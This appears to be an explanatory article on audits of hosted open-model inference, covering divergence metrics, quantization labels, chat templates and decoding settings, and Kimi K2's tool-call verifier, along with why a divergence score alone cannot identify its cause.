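Most people who use large open models send requests to a company that hosts the model and returns only text. Users who think one host's version is worse often suspect quantization. Audits confirm that hosts differ, but they also find many causes besides quantization.

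#### Checking replies token by token

In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) compared five hosts of Llama-3.1-8B in November 2025. They sent each host the same 2,000 prompts and asked for the most probable token at every step. Then they fed the replies through their own BF16 copy of the model. For each token, they recorded the gap between its internal score in their copy and the score of the copy's first choice, which is zero when the two tokens match. They averaged this gap over about 500,000 tokens per host and compared it with the averages for their own BF16, FP8 and four-bit versions.

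Groq's replies fell between those of the researchers' BF16 version and those of a version with an FP8 cache, consistent with the configuration Groq advertised. SiliconFlow's replies were close to those of the FP8 version, and this also matched what SiliconFlow advertised. Replies from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more.

The last two, Cerebras and DeepInfra, had a simpler explanation than heavy quantization. Both hosts used an older chat template, the format that marks who is speaking and adds standing instructions before the user's message, so their models read a slightly different prompt. Karvonen and colleagues think this accounts for much of the divergence, though they didn't separate it from other causes. They treat a high score as a sign of a different setup rather than a worse model.

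In their controlled experiments on Qwen3-30B-A3B, changing the inference software produced about as large a gap as four-bit quantization. They measured the same kind of gap as before, but with random sampling that used the same random numbers on both sides. The average gap was 0.01 for an FP8 version, 0.05 for a four-bit version, and 0.06 for the unquantized 16-bit model run in Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM. An auditor who knew only this score could have mistaken the unquantized model for a four-bit one.

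Even obviously corrupted text can have causes other than rounding. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen. It caused Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts and obvious syntax errors in code, and it went undetected for weeks.

#### Deviation and benchmark scores

*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) audited DeepSeek's own service and six other hosts of its model. Both measures in the audit used DeepSeek's service as the reference, not a BF16 baseline.

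For the first, they sent 12 fixed prompts to each host 50 times and asked for one token. They counted the answers, calculated their KL divergence from the probabilities DeepSeek reported, and subtracted the divergence expected by chance.

For the second, they had each host write 20 texts of 500 tokens. DeepSeek's service then supplied the probability $p_t(y_t)$ of each token $y_t$ in the text, along with the average surprise $H(p_t)$ to expect at that position. The drift of a text is

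$$D = \left|\frac{1}{500}\sum_{t=1}^{500}\big(-\log p_t(y_t) - H(p_t)\big)\right|.$$

If a host draws its tokens from the same probabilities as DeepSeek, the surprises should average out and $D$ should be close to zero.

| Host | Average divergence | Median drift | Largest drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | −0.001 | 0.005 | 0.035 |
| DeepInfra, labelled FP8 | 0.119 | 0.005 | 0.035 |
| DigitalOcean | 0.125 | 0.009 | 0.060 |
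| Ark | 0.159 | 0.007 | 0.029 |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.188 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| StreamLake | 0.295 | 0.004 | 0.050 |
| Aliyun | 0.570 | 0.008 | 0.029 |

All six outside hosts differed significantly from DeepSeek on the first measure. The only host with FP8 in its label had the smallest average divergence, so the label was a poor guide to which hosts diverged most. This doesn't show that FP8 is harmless, because the other hosts may also have used it.

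Neither measure had much detectable association with accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. This fits the earlier finding that models can give different answers without getting fewer right. The evidence is weak, though, because with only seven hosts, a correlation would have to reach about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level.

DigitalOcean's version, which had the largest drift, showed a possible sign of harm on long tasks. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a computer's command line, it passed 82.6% of the tasks in the quarter with the least model output and 13.6% in the quarter with the most. But longer tasks are usually harder for any model, and DigitalOcean's gap from the comparison didn't grow steadily with length. Wu and colleagues also note that timeouts and request limits can cause failures, and that they measured drift and task performance at different times.

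#### Kimi K2 and its tool calls

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the open model Kimi K2, publishes a program for checking third-party hosts of the model. The program sends a host a fixed set of prompts and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's service, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. It checks whether the hosted model calls a tool when Moonshot's version does, and whether the calls have the right format.

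Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists results from 15 November 2025 for the reasoning version of Kimi K2. Moonshot's standard service made 1,958 tool calls, its faster "Turbo" service made 1,984, and the host Fireworks made 1,703, 13% fewer than the standard service. Every call had a valid format, so a check of the format alone would have found no difference, although an agent that calls tools less often may behave quite differently. Karvonen and colleagues report that some hosts of Kimi K2 matched the reference only 61 to 72% of the time on such measures.

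Quantization is only one possible cause. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported to wrong decoding settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. The company responded by enforcing the right settings on its own service, but it still found widespread differences between that service and other hosts. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer who used the verifier to debug Kimi K2's tool calls on vLLM recommends using versions of the model with updated chat templates.

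#### What an auditor would need to know

A host's replies can diverge from a reference because of rounded activations, rounded weights, an eight-bit cache, an old template or a software bug, and a single divergence score doesn't distinguish between these causes. A score that fits a particular format also doesn't prove that the host used it. SiliconFlow's score fits FP8, but a 16-bit model with a slightly different prompt might have had the same score.

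A host's "FP8" label may mean that the activations are in FP8, or that only the weights are, as on the A100 chips that Jang and colleagues used. If the activations are in FP8, the result can still depend on how many activations share each scale and whether the scales have an upper limit.

To attribute a difference to activation quantization, an auditor would need the host to run W8A16 and W8A8 versions with the same weights, template, decoding settings, software and cache, and to repeat the W8A16 run to measure ordinary variation between runs. A host could do this easily on its own machines, but a customer who sees only the replies can't.
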